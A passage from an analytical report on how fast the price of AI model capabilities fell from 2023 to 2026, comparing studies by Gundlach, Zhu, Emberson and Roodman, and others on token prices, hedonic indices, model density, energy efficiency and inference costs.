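| AIME practice | All open-weight | 55 | 2.7-fold | 1.4 to 5.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Frontier, all | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the frontier results as the price falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. For SWE-bench Verified, the interval for that factor includes values below 1, so those data are also consistent with a price rise.

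These rates are much lower than Epoch AI's median of 50-fold. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons: they counted the extra tokens that newer models use, their data start later and miss the first years of the market, and they had almost ten times as many models per test. The first reason may matter less than the other two. Epoch AI checked six of its own trends and found that the cost of running the test had fallen about as fast as the price per token. The largest gap was 200-fold against 400-fold a year.

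Two choices in the method may exaggerate the fall in prices. The researchers counted price cuts for existing models but left out price increases, reasoning that these usually happen when a cheap seller stops offering an old model. The frontier filter also keeps a new model only if it is cheaper or better than earlier ones, so some of the decline may be due to chance, as in any record of the cheapest cases.

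### Splitting the fall into its causes

Anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in open-weight prices to better technology, and any faster fall among other models to shrinking profits. They then remove the effect of cheaper hardware and call the rest algorithmic progress, a term they use broadly to include better data and distillation. The table shows the results for GPQA Diamond and the AIME problems.

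| Part of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME practice |
|---|---|---|
| Total, all frontier models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Competition (all models ÷ open-weight models) | 1.15-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43-fold | 1.43-fold |
| Remainder | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the remainder accounts for 70% of the fall for GPQA Diamond and competition for only 9%. For the AIME problems, competition accounts for 37%. The two remainders are close to each other, but their 90% intervals are wide, at 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 for AIME.

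Gundlach and colleagues probably made an error in the hardware step. They assume that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, but the Epoch AI estimate they cite is that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the remainder for GPQA Diamond from 3.2-fold to about 3.5-fold, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

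The assumption about open-weight prices is harder to check. In their 2025 post, Gundlach and colleagues reported that sellers charged significantly different prices for the same open-weight model, which suggests that competition had not yet pushed all prices down to cost. Some of the difference is due to speed, since a seller who uses smaller batches can answer faster and charge more. Using the lowest price reduces this problem, but the seller offering it may be losing money to attract customers. If profits on open-weight models also shrank between 2024 and 2025, competition caused part of the 4.6-fold fall too.

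Growing demand can also lower prices without any new method, because a seller with more users can fill larger batches of requests. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge such economies of scale but believe they had little effect on the low-cost sellers in their data.

The comparison can also overstate the effect of shrinking profits. If companies that keep their models private made faster technical progress at maths, the 2.5-fold gap for the AIME problems would reflect better technology instead. However, among models that scored between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond, prices for private and open-weight models taken together dropped suddenly, while open-weight prices alone did not, which suggests competition. The drop must have come mostly from new models entering at lower prices, since Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a company changing a private model's price after release.

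The estimate of threefold progress is hardest to reconcile with the result for all open-weight models. Without the frontier filter, their prices on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have achieved. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers design many models for goals other than a low price on one test, such as speed or another skill. That is plausible, but it means the threefold rate applies to the cheapest suitable model at each date and is a poor guide to a typical one.

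### Faster falls for newer abilities

The average also combines very different rates of decline for models of different ability. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Hardware would account for a 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold fall in the lowest group, which leaves little for better models or software to explain.

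One explanation is that the highest scores were new during the study, while models had reached the lowest ones long before it began. Epoch AI's older prices also show slower declines as a single level of ability gets older. The price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU fell about 17-fold a year from November 2021 to December 2023, then about 3.5-fold a year until October 2024. By then, the cheapest model to match GPT-3 was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, at $0.07 per million tokens. It scored 75%, far above GPT-3's 43.9%, so apparently no seller found it worthwhile to offer a weaker model for less.

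If this pattern is general, the price of each new ability falls steeply at first and then more slowly, so the average price keeps falling steeply only if new abilities keep appearing. Alternatively, stronger models may benefit more from particular methods, and Gundlach and colleagues mention distillation and mixture-of-experts as candidates. Among open-weight models, they found that mixture-of-experts models were usually the cheapest way to get high scores, while dense models were cheapest at low scores and stopped improving at about 60% correct. They don't treat this as proof that the design caused the saving, because the mixture-of-experts models were also newer.

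### How much distillation explains

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes accepts the threefold estimate and proposes that distillation is the main cause. As the largest models improve, developers can use their output to train better small models, which reach scores that used to require a larger model.

A commenter objected that distillation should lower costs only once, because small models suddenly improve when developers first adopt it and then merely keep pace with large ones. Byrnes replied with an example in which Alice distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and Bob distils the stronger Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. Because Bob starts from a better model, his smaller one may get the same scores as Alice's and cost 2.5 times less to run. The price of a given score can therefore keep falling even if the relative advantage of distillation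 doesn't grow.

Byrnes doesn't measure how much of the fall in running costs comes from distillation, and longer training on more text could explain much of it. Unlike distillation, longer training doesn't need ever stronger teacher models, though it makes each model more expensive to train.

### Ability per parameter

A measure of ability that doesn't use prices avoids the problem of profit margins. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's density as

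*ρ* = *N*′/*N*,

where *N* is its number of parameters and *N*′ is the number that a reference model would need to get the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

To find *N*′, the researchers trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters. They fitted one curve that predicts loss from size and another that predicts test scores from loss, then used both to work out how large a reference model would need to be to match a given model's score. They applied the method to 29 open-weight base models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. The first LLaMA models had densities below 0.1, and the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density at each date doubled about every 3.3 months. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing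 Law"*, a later version of the study covered 51 models up to April 2025 and found a doubling every 3.5 months, or about 11-fold a year.

This is much faster than the 4.6-fold fall in open-weight prices, even though a model with fewer parameters should be cheaper to run. The rates cover different years and tests, and the densing law tracks only the densest model at each date, whatever its size, so an equally dense model may not exist at every level of ability. The largest reference model is also far smaller than most of the models it is used to assess, so the estimates of *N*′ rely on extrapolation. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers have tuned their models to the tests, which would inflate the trend. The team also develops MiniCPM, a family of small models that includes some of the densest in the study.

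Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density mainly to more and better training data. They found that compressing a large model usually lowered its density. Of the models made by distilling or trimming a larger one, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its original. This finding doesn't contradict Byrnes, because a distilled model can be less dense than its teacher and still do better than an equally small model trained without a teacher.

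Some abilities cannot fit into fewer parameters. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) distinguishes skills such as reasoning, which a better method can store more compactly, from isolated facts, which a model has to memorise one by one. Li wrote 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the founding year of a little-known museum, and tested 100 open-weight models with known release dates. If facts had followed the densing law, scores for models of a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. They rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

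Li built some of this result into the test, because he discarded questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. That would strengthen the link between score and size, though it isn't clear why it would hide improvement over time. He also found that a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters predict its knowledge better than its active parameters do. So although such a model can save operations on each token, the seller still has to pay for the memory that holds the facts. A small model with a search engine could avoid some of this cost by looking facts up.

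### Ability per watt

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) scores models that can run on a personal computer by dividing their accuracy by the power the chip draws. It uses about a million real chat requests and reasoning questions, along with two standard tests. Accuracy per watt for the best combination of model and chip rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7.

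The 3.1-fold gain took two years, or about 1.8-fold a year, so it doesn't match the threefold yearly rate of Gundlach and colleagues, who cite it as similar. It also comes from a rise in accuracy, as the share of requests that a local model could handle went from 23.2% to 71.3%. Pilz and colleagues would call this a performance effect, meaning more ability for the same power, whereas the price study measured the access effect, meaning the same ability for less money. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so further improvement in accuracy on these requests could add at most another 1.4-fold, however cheap a given level of ability becomes.

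Energy per answer is closer to a running cost than power is, because it also counts how long the chip takes. By this measure, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found an 18-fold improvement over the two years. Models again contributed a factor of 3.1, and hardware contributed a factor of 5.9, since newer chips also answer faster. These tests ran one request at a time. A company that batches its users' requests was already using its chips more fully in 2023, so its savings from newer hardware may have been quite different.

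## Whether prices kept falling in 2025 and 2026

The price studies described so far all end in November 2025 or earlier. Two newer studies include 2026, and their results differ widely. One finds that the price of a given ability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025, with no fall in the first seven months of 2026. The other finds that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023.

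### Two ways to follow a price

The slower estimate comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), by Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 sellers, mostly using archived web pages, and then calculated two kinds of price index.

A matched-model index follows each model's price from month to month and averages the changes. A new model has no earlier price, so it joins the comparison only in its second month. A hedonic index estimates how much more sellers charge for a more capable model, and uses this to work out how the price would have changed if ability had stayed the same.

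An invented market with two models in January and four in February shows the difference.

| Model | Ability | January price | February price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point | $2 | $2 |
| B | 2 points | $4 | $4 |
| C | 2 points | not yet on sale | $2 |
| D | 3 points | not yet on sale | $4 |

The matched-model index uses only A and B, so it shows no change. The hedonic index uses all four. The average price (a geometric mean) is the same in both months, but average ability has risen from 1.5 points to 2. In January an extra point of ability doubled the price, so at that rate an extra half point multiplies it by √2, or about 1.41. The price adjusted for ability has therefore fallen by 29%. A buyer who needs exactly two points of ability can switch from B to C and save 50%.

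Zhu's hedonic index comes from the equation

log *p* = α + *βθ* + *δₜ* + remainder,

where *p* is the price per million tokens, *θ* the model's ability, *β* the extra charge for ability and *δₜ* the price level in month *t* once ability is accounted for. He fitted it to 13 months at a time, because *β* changes. No single test covers every model, so he combined 4,605 scores on 64 tests into one ability scale, much as Ho, Denain and colleagues did. The monthly change in *δ* then equals the change in the average log price minus *β* times the change in average ability.

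From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year and the hedonic index fell by 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. In logs, the hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year. The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07, but the improvement in their ability was equivalent to a price fall of 0.58. Existing models became only slightly cheaper on average, so at list prices most of the saving was available only to customers who switched to newer ones.

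### A fall that came in steps

The hedonic index dropped sharply in a few individual months, when cheap new models entered the data. A model could enter the data up to a month after its release.

| Month | Fall in adjusted price | Largest contributors |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 14% | DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini |
| May 2025 | 10% | GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini |
| September 2025 | 21% | GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini |

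Half of the total decline came in February and September. Models that were already on sale contributed almost nothing in any of the three months. The February drop is the least certain, because eight of that month's 15 new entries were older models that the archive first recorded then. Starting the calculation one month later to exclude this drop lowers the yearly rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

All of the decline took place in 2025. From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05 (interval −0.19 to +0.28), so the adjusted price may have fallen by as much as 17% or risen by as much as 32%.

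A steady trend of 0.51 a year would have lowered the index by 0.30 in seven months, which is outside Zhu's interval. Any steady fall of up to 28% a year would fit within it. The trend could also be uneven. If steps like the three in 2025 arrive at random, at that year's pace, about one seven-month stretch in seven will contain none. Zhu's interval reflects uncertainty about the models' abilities and about which listings he observed, but not about when developers release cheap models. The timing of big releases cannot be the whole explanation, because the smaller movements of 2025, which added up to a further fall of 0.33, stopped too.

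A one-off drop would explain the flat months of 2026, but 2025 had at least three separate drops, so this explanation requires several one-off savings that happened to arrive close together and then ran out. A conditional trend should have continued, because frontier spending was still growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent research, reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The flat months therefore fit a conditional trend as poorly as a lasting one, and cannot help to choose between them.

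### Leaked test questions

A hedonic index is only as good as its measure of ability, which leaked test questions can distort.

Ten of Zhu's tests serve as anchors, which link older and newer models on one scale. He compared models of similar estimated ability released in different years. On six of the nine anchors he could check this way, scores also depended on release year. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

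Removing the six suspect tests barely changed the ranking of the models (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.998), but it slowed the estimated fall in price. How much it slowed depends on how the calculation treats errors in the ability estimates. Zhu's main method, chosen in advance, draws 20 plausible ability values for each model from the range that its scores allow, which tends to understate the link between ability and price. A second method pulls imprecise estimates towards the average for models that went on sale in the same month, and a third treats every estimate as exact.

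| Treatment of errors | Yearly fall in logs, all ten anchors | Yearly fall in logs, six removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (main method) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Imprecise estimates adjusted | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The central estimates range from a fall of 29% a year to 59% a year. The index can change this much while the ranking stays the same because it depends on how far apart the models are, not just their order. The average ability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the suspect tests. But removing those tests roughly halves the estimated extra charge for a standard deviation of ability under the second and third methods, so the same improvement counts for about half as much.

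Zhu does not know whether the suspect tests should be excluded. He identified them with his own check, so the slower rates without them cannot confirm that they leaked, and the four remaining tests may also have leaked. Without the suspect tests, two of the three intervals include the possibility that adjusted prices did not fall.

### The cost of a completed task

Zhu's main rates are for prices per token, so they leave out how much each model writes. For example, in *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analogue circuits, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon costs the same per token as its Gemini 4 Argon but writes about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer.

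Zhu tried to allow for this by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it needed to finish a fixed set of tests. But the company Artificial Analysis had counted those tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so he had to apply the same counts to every earlier month. Two-thirds of the observations therefore rely on a count made later, and his figures miss any change over time in how many tokens a model used.

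He calculated three versions of the index, each starting in a different month. Two show task prices rising, by 0.31 and 0.79 a year in logs, and one shows them falling by 0.48. All three intervals include zero, so the data don't establish whether prices rose or fell. The first interval runs from a 46% yearly fall to a fourfold yearly rise.

The November 2026 version of the paper withdraws the first version's stronger claim about task prices and lowers the main rate per token from 0.73 to 0.51 a year. The earlier figure included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. The index fell steeply that month because the set of listings changed. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero.

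Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI measured task costs more directly in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026). As Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains, they used five tests of mathematics, science and puzzle games, and calculated the cost of reaching each score, including all the tokens a model used. At each date they took the cheapest model that could reach the score. This cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

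Their main example is the cost of scoring 81% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. An OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 reached that score for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004. The cost fell 725-fold, or at least 80-fold a year, which is much faster than is typical of their results. Costs fell by 39% to 43% a quarter for games (7-fold to 9-fold a year) and by 50% to 52% a quarter for mathematics (16-fold to 19-fold a year).

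Costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a new score. Across the five tests, they fell by an average of 66% a quarter at that point and 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year, although only three of the tests showed the pattern clearly. The two rates describe newer and older levels of ability, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* also reports. They therefore do not show a slowdown between 2023 and 2026, although Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* suggests the lower rate could mean that AI progress is slowing.

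One possible cause is that the first seller of a new ability can charge extra until competitors arrive, but Emberson and Roodman did not test this. Whatever the cause, the 13-fold average depends on models continuing to reach new scores.

Leaked questions may affect this study as well. Tom's Hardware reports that costs fell faster on tests that don't randomise their questions, which are easier for developers to train for. Emberson and Roodman warn that the exact rate is uncertain because the data cover three years and can reasonably be averaged in several ways.

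### Why the two estimates differ

A 13-fold yearly fall is 2.56 in natural logs. That is five times Zhu's main estimate and more than twice the top of his highest interval, but the studies address different questions.

| Estimate | Whose price | Period | Unit | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Each model already on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | Token | 1.07-fold |
| Zhu, adjusted for ability | All models with test scores | January 2025 to July 2026 | Token | 1.7-fold |
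| Zhu, cheapest above the median ability of January 2025 | One model at a time | January 2025 to July 2026 | Token | 1.6-fold |
| Zhu, cheapest above the top quarter's threshold | One model at a time | January 2025 to July 2026 | Token | 2.3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Models on the price-performance frontier | April 2024 to November 2025 | Whole test | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest model for each score | 2023 to 2026 | Test question | 13-fold |

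Emberson and Roodman assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's index averages over the whole market, including old and overpriced models. In the invented market above, the first method shows a saving of 50% and the second a saving of 29%. But this difference in method cannot explain most of the gap between their results, because when Zhu tracked the cheapest model above a fixed ability in his own data, the price still fell only 1.6-fold or 2.3-fold a year.

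The choice of ability levels matters more. Several models had already passed each of Zhu's two thresholds by January 2025, whereas Emberson and Roodman include scores that models first reached during the study, and costs fall fastest just after a score is first reached. Their record also begins in 2023, so it includes the early years of the market.

Counting the tokens used for each task could make the estimated fall in prices slower or faster. Gundlach and colleagues found a slower fall when they counted tokens, because newer models tend to write more. In Emberson and Roodman's analysis, the buyer can choose reasoning settings and token budgets as well as models. Picking a new model that answers briefly could make the cost of a task fall faster than the price of a token. Zhu could not test this because his task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest at some score in Emberson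 and Roodman's data.

*Razavi-Bench* shows both patterns on a single test. The cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply, so a buyer who looks for the cheapest adequate model can save a great deal. But the median full-credit answer cost $0.039 from models released since July 2026, only a quarter less than the $0.052 from models released before 2026. That fall came from cheaper models starting to answer correctly. Within each question, the cost of a full-credit answer rose because answer length grew faster than token prices fell.

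The measured decline also depends on how models are weighted. Zhu found that adjusted prices fell 7-fold a year across 56 models with known 2025 usage on the marketplace OpenRouter. When he gave more weight to models that processed more tokens, they fell about 22-fold a year. These figures come from a small sample and a simpler version of his index, but they suggest that counting every listing equally understates the savings of active buyers.

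Emberson and Roodman's measure comes closer to the cost of a fixed level of capability, but lucky or specially trained models can skew it more easily. Zhu's index better reflects the market as a whole. The two conflict most directly over 2026. Zhu's index was flat until July, while Tom's Hardware reports that the cost of a given score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, barely moved for a year and then fell steeply in mid-2026.

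### A claimed break in May 2024

If prices fall in steps, one large step might mark a permanent change in how fast they fall. Du (2026) claims in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that such a change happened in May 2024, when competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. That month, OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4 a year earlier, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek offered a model for $0.14.

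The evidence for the break is a Chow test, which checks whether separate trend lines before and after a date fit much better than one line through the whole record. Du tried every possible date in a series of 60 prices and kept the one with the highest test statistic, 5.74, for which he reports a 0.005 probability of arising by chance. That probability is correct only for a date chosen in advance. For a search over the middle 70% of a record, the 5% threshold in standard tables is about 5.9, so the break falls just short of significance at that level. Only 16 of the 60 prices predate the break.

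The test also cannot identify what caused the fall in cost. Du attributes essentially all of it to better software and model design, because cheaper hardware does not explain it. But the part that hardware does not explain includes shrinking profits as well as better technology, so it cannot show which of them lowered the cost.

If competition did make prices fall faster, the effect should fade as profits run out. One of Du's other measures, the quality buyers get per dollar, seems to show this. It rose about 4.1-fold during 2024 but only 1.04-fold from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025. Zhu, however, found that adjusted prices fell substantially in 2025. Du's method compares every model with the one that has the most quality points per dollar, which can easily be a very cheap, weak model. In his data for March 2026, the other 316 models were compared with two priced at $0.01.

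Du also reports that prices halved every 1.1 years among cheap models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones, with almost no trend among the most expensive (flagship) models. Because he defines these groups by price, a model that becomes much cheaper moves to another group, so the rates do not measure how fast the price of a given level of ability fell.

His headline figure, a 600-fold fall since 2020, depends on which model he ends with. It compares GPT-3 at $60 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 in February 2025. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) starts from the same GPT-3 price but ends with GPT-5.6 Luna, released more than a year after Gemini 2.0 Flash, and finds only a 60-fold fall.

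### New models and prices in late 2026

In autumn 2026, developers were still selling better models at lower list prices. Each pair of prices in the table is per million input tokens and per million output tokens. The last column uses Zhu's weighting of three input tokens to one output token.

| Model | Developer | Input | Output | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 | $20 | $8 |
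| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | $2 | $10 | $4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | $2 | $10 | $4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.20 |

Opus 5.5 costs less than its predecessor, Opus 5. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports Anthropic's claim that it performs as well as the company's more expensive Fable 5.1 on many tasks. The newsletter thezvi reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI presents GPT-6.1 Sol as close in quality to its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, for much less money. The next issue, *AI #189*, gives the price of Haiku 5.5. A matched-model index would miss all of these releases. A hedonic index would fall if the sellers' claims about ability are right, but independent tests would have to confirm those claims.

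Cheap models seem to catch up with expensive ones quickly. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* finds that the budget models of mid-2026 matched the flagship models of one quarter earlier on most tests of professional work and multi-step tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that prices for cheap and mid-priced models fell in the summer of 2026, while prices for the most capable models held steady or fell more slowly.

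A task can cost more even when list prices fall. Anthropic charged 75% less to store a prompt for reuse with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that the cost of a task in Artificial Analysis's tests still rose from $3.14 to $3.69, because the newer model's reasoning and answers cost more.

### Chip shortages

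More expensive hardware may have held AI prices up in 2026. Tom's Hardware says energy and computing hardware prices soared that year, and Epoch AI wrote in November that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. A shortage of memory chips would especially affect inference, which depends heavily on fast memory.

A shortage raises the cost of every answer, but the increase is mostly a one-time one. Suppose it doubles the cost of running a chip. If better models and software cut the cost of a given ability 3.2-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for GPQA Diamond, they would offset the increase in about seven months. At Zhu's slower rate, that would take about 16 months. Prices would stop falling permanently only if hardware costs rose every year by as much as better models and software reduced the cost of each answer.

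The supply of computing power was growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips Broadcom shipped for Google's TPU line doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. It also estimates that total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate of agent capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips, so it should have grown more slowly than arithmetic capacity if memory had become the tightest limit. Buyers may still have paid much more for the memory they got.

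Some evidence also suggests a longer squeeze. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that when the AI boom began, factories were already making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could switch capacity to AI. Partly for this reason, the world's supply of AI computing has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, but manufacturers can redirect existing capacity only once. Further growth depends on how fast companies build new factories and power stations. Demand is growing faster than capacity by at least one measure, token use, which Tom's Hardware says rose more than 25-fold in a year. Many of those tokens come from small models that need little computing, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.

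List prices show little sign of the shortage. Zhu's matched-model index was almost unchanged from January to July 2026, so sellers did not generally charge more for existing models. They may have accepted lower profits, set higher prices for new models or limited how much customers could use. thezvi reports that OpenAI cut some usage limits on its subscriptions in the autumn, which raises the price of heavy use without changing any list price. So far, the pressure looks more temporary than lasting, because sellers kept releasing cheaper models while hardware was scarce. That would change if demand outgrew the supply from new factories for several years.

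## Whether cheap models depend on rising spending at the frontier

Developers kept releasing cheaper models in 2025 and 2026 while frontier budgets grew, so prices alone can't show whether the savings depend on that growth. Indirect evidence comes from how smaller developers keep up with the leaders and how much computing past inventions required.

### What followers get from the frontier

Cheap models benefit from frontier spending most directly through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's output. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute they need several-fold, though probably less than 10-fold. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation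 was only one part of its training method, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing the two preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time. Savings on a single narrow ability can be much larger.

Competitors also learn what is possible from a new frontier model. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with far less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that training o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

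The largest developers make many of the inventions that others use. OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and followers that copy the results avoid part of that cost, though the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

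In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that distillation makes existing abilities cheaper but doesn't create new ones. If the frontier stalled, followers could therefore keep cutting costs for a while by distilling existing models and copying published inventions, but these savings would eventually run out.

### Savings without a moving frontier

Researchers have also kept cutting the cost of abilities that frontier models surpassed long ago. The cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell about 2.5-fold a year for seven years, according to figures Willison quotes, although a stronger model helped to filter some of the training data. In their experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained every model at a small scale. The compute needed to reach a fixed score still fell 1.57-fold a year, so larger training runs cannot explain the reduction.

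Some methods are first developed in small experiments and later used in large models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted methods from the contest, such as the optimizer Muon (METR, 2026).

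A shortage of chips can also push developers towards efficiency. Export controls had limited DeepSeek's access to the best hardware. According to Epoch AI, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. However, DeepSeek gained most from methods that work best at large scale, so a developer with much smaller training runs would gain less from them.

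Ho's review also gives reason to doubt that efficiency depends on ever larger training runs. Models improved over the preceding year even though training compute grew little. Ho thinks this is easier to explain by better data than by scale. But OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, so this progress may still depend on growing budgets.

The two explanations can both be partly right. In the notation used earlier for the logarithm of cost, a mixed trend is

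*c*(*t*) = *c*₀ − *gt* − *b*[*s*(*t*) − *s*(0)],

where *g* is the rate at which costs would fall anyway and the last term is the saving that depends on frontier spending, *s*. Suppose the cost of some ability falls 10-fold a year, and 2.5-fold of this would happen without any growth at the frontier. The other 4-fold depends on that growth. If frontier spending stalled, the cost would go on falling by 60% a year instead of 90%. Nobody has measured the split for current models.

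### Cheaper abilities and more expensive records

Frontier models can become more expensive to run while every existing ability becomes cheaper. Suppose the cost of running a test at any fixed score falls 5-fold a year, and each year's record score takes 25 times as much computing as the previous record on the same technology. The table shows the cost of running the test at four scores, each a record in the year it first appears.

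| Year | Score A | Score B | Score C | Score D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | not yet reached | not yet reached | not yet reached |
| 1 | $20 | $500 | not yet reached | not yet reached |
| 2 | $4 | $100 | $2,500 | not yet reached |
| 3 | $0.80 | $20 | $500 | $12,500 |

Each score gets 5 times cheaper every year, but the cost of setting a new record rises 5-fold every year. A buyer who always spends $100 can afford the year 0 record in year 0, the year 1 record in year 2 and the year 2 record in year 4, and so advances at half the speed of the frontier.

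Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern in *The Price of Progress*. While the price of reaching a fixed score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, the cost of running the best model on each of their three tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. The rates of increase are uncertain because each test had only five to seven record-setting models. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

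A fixed budget slowed progress far more on GPQA Diamond than on the AIME practice problems or SWE-bench Verified. On GPQA Diamond, models on the price-performance frontier improved about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for the cost of running them. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, record scores rose only 14% and 12% faster than cost-adjusted scores. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved maths and programming without directly raising running costs.

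Higher running costs could also make new teacher models more expensive to develop, because reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of answers. If the fall in AI costs depends on new teacher models, sustaining it would then take a growing budget.

### Ord and Denain on the cost of long reasoning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thinks the cost of running the best models will become a lasting burden. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), he argued that reinforcement learning helps mostly by letting models make good use of longer reasoning, which users pay for again with every question.

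Ord's main figures come from OpenAI's charts for o1. Using 100 times more compute for inference raised the model's AIME score from around 20% to around 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from around 33% to around 66%. At that rate, matching the larger gain would take roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord concluded that developers had been able to scale up reinforcement learning this much only because they started from a very low base, and that most future gains from this kind of training would require models to write many times more reasoning tokens.

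Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). He agreed that the gains come largely with longer reasoning, but argued that the cost of each new ability soon falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about 3-fold over eight months, or about 5-fold a year. Denain put the general trend "very roughly" at 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At those rates, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

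He also doubted the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and developers may have got better at reinforcement learning since then. In one study, extra compute raised scores more than twice as steeply with a newer method as with the one DeepSeek had introduced, although at a much smaller scale than o1.

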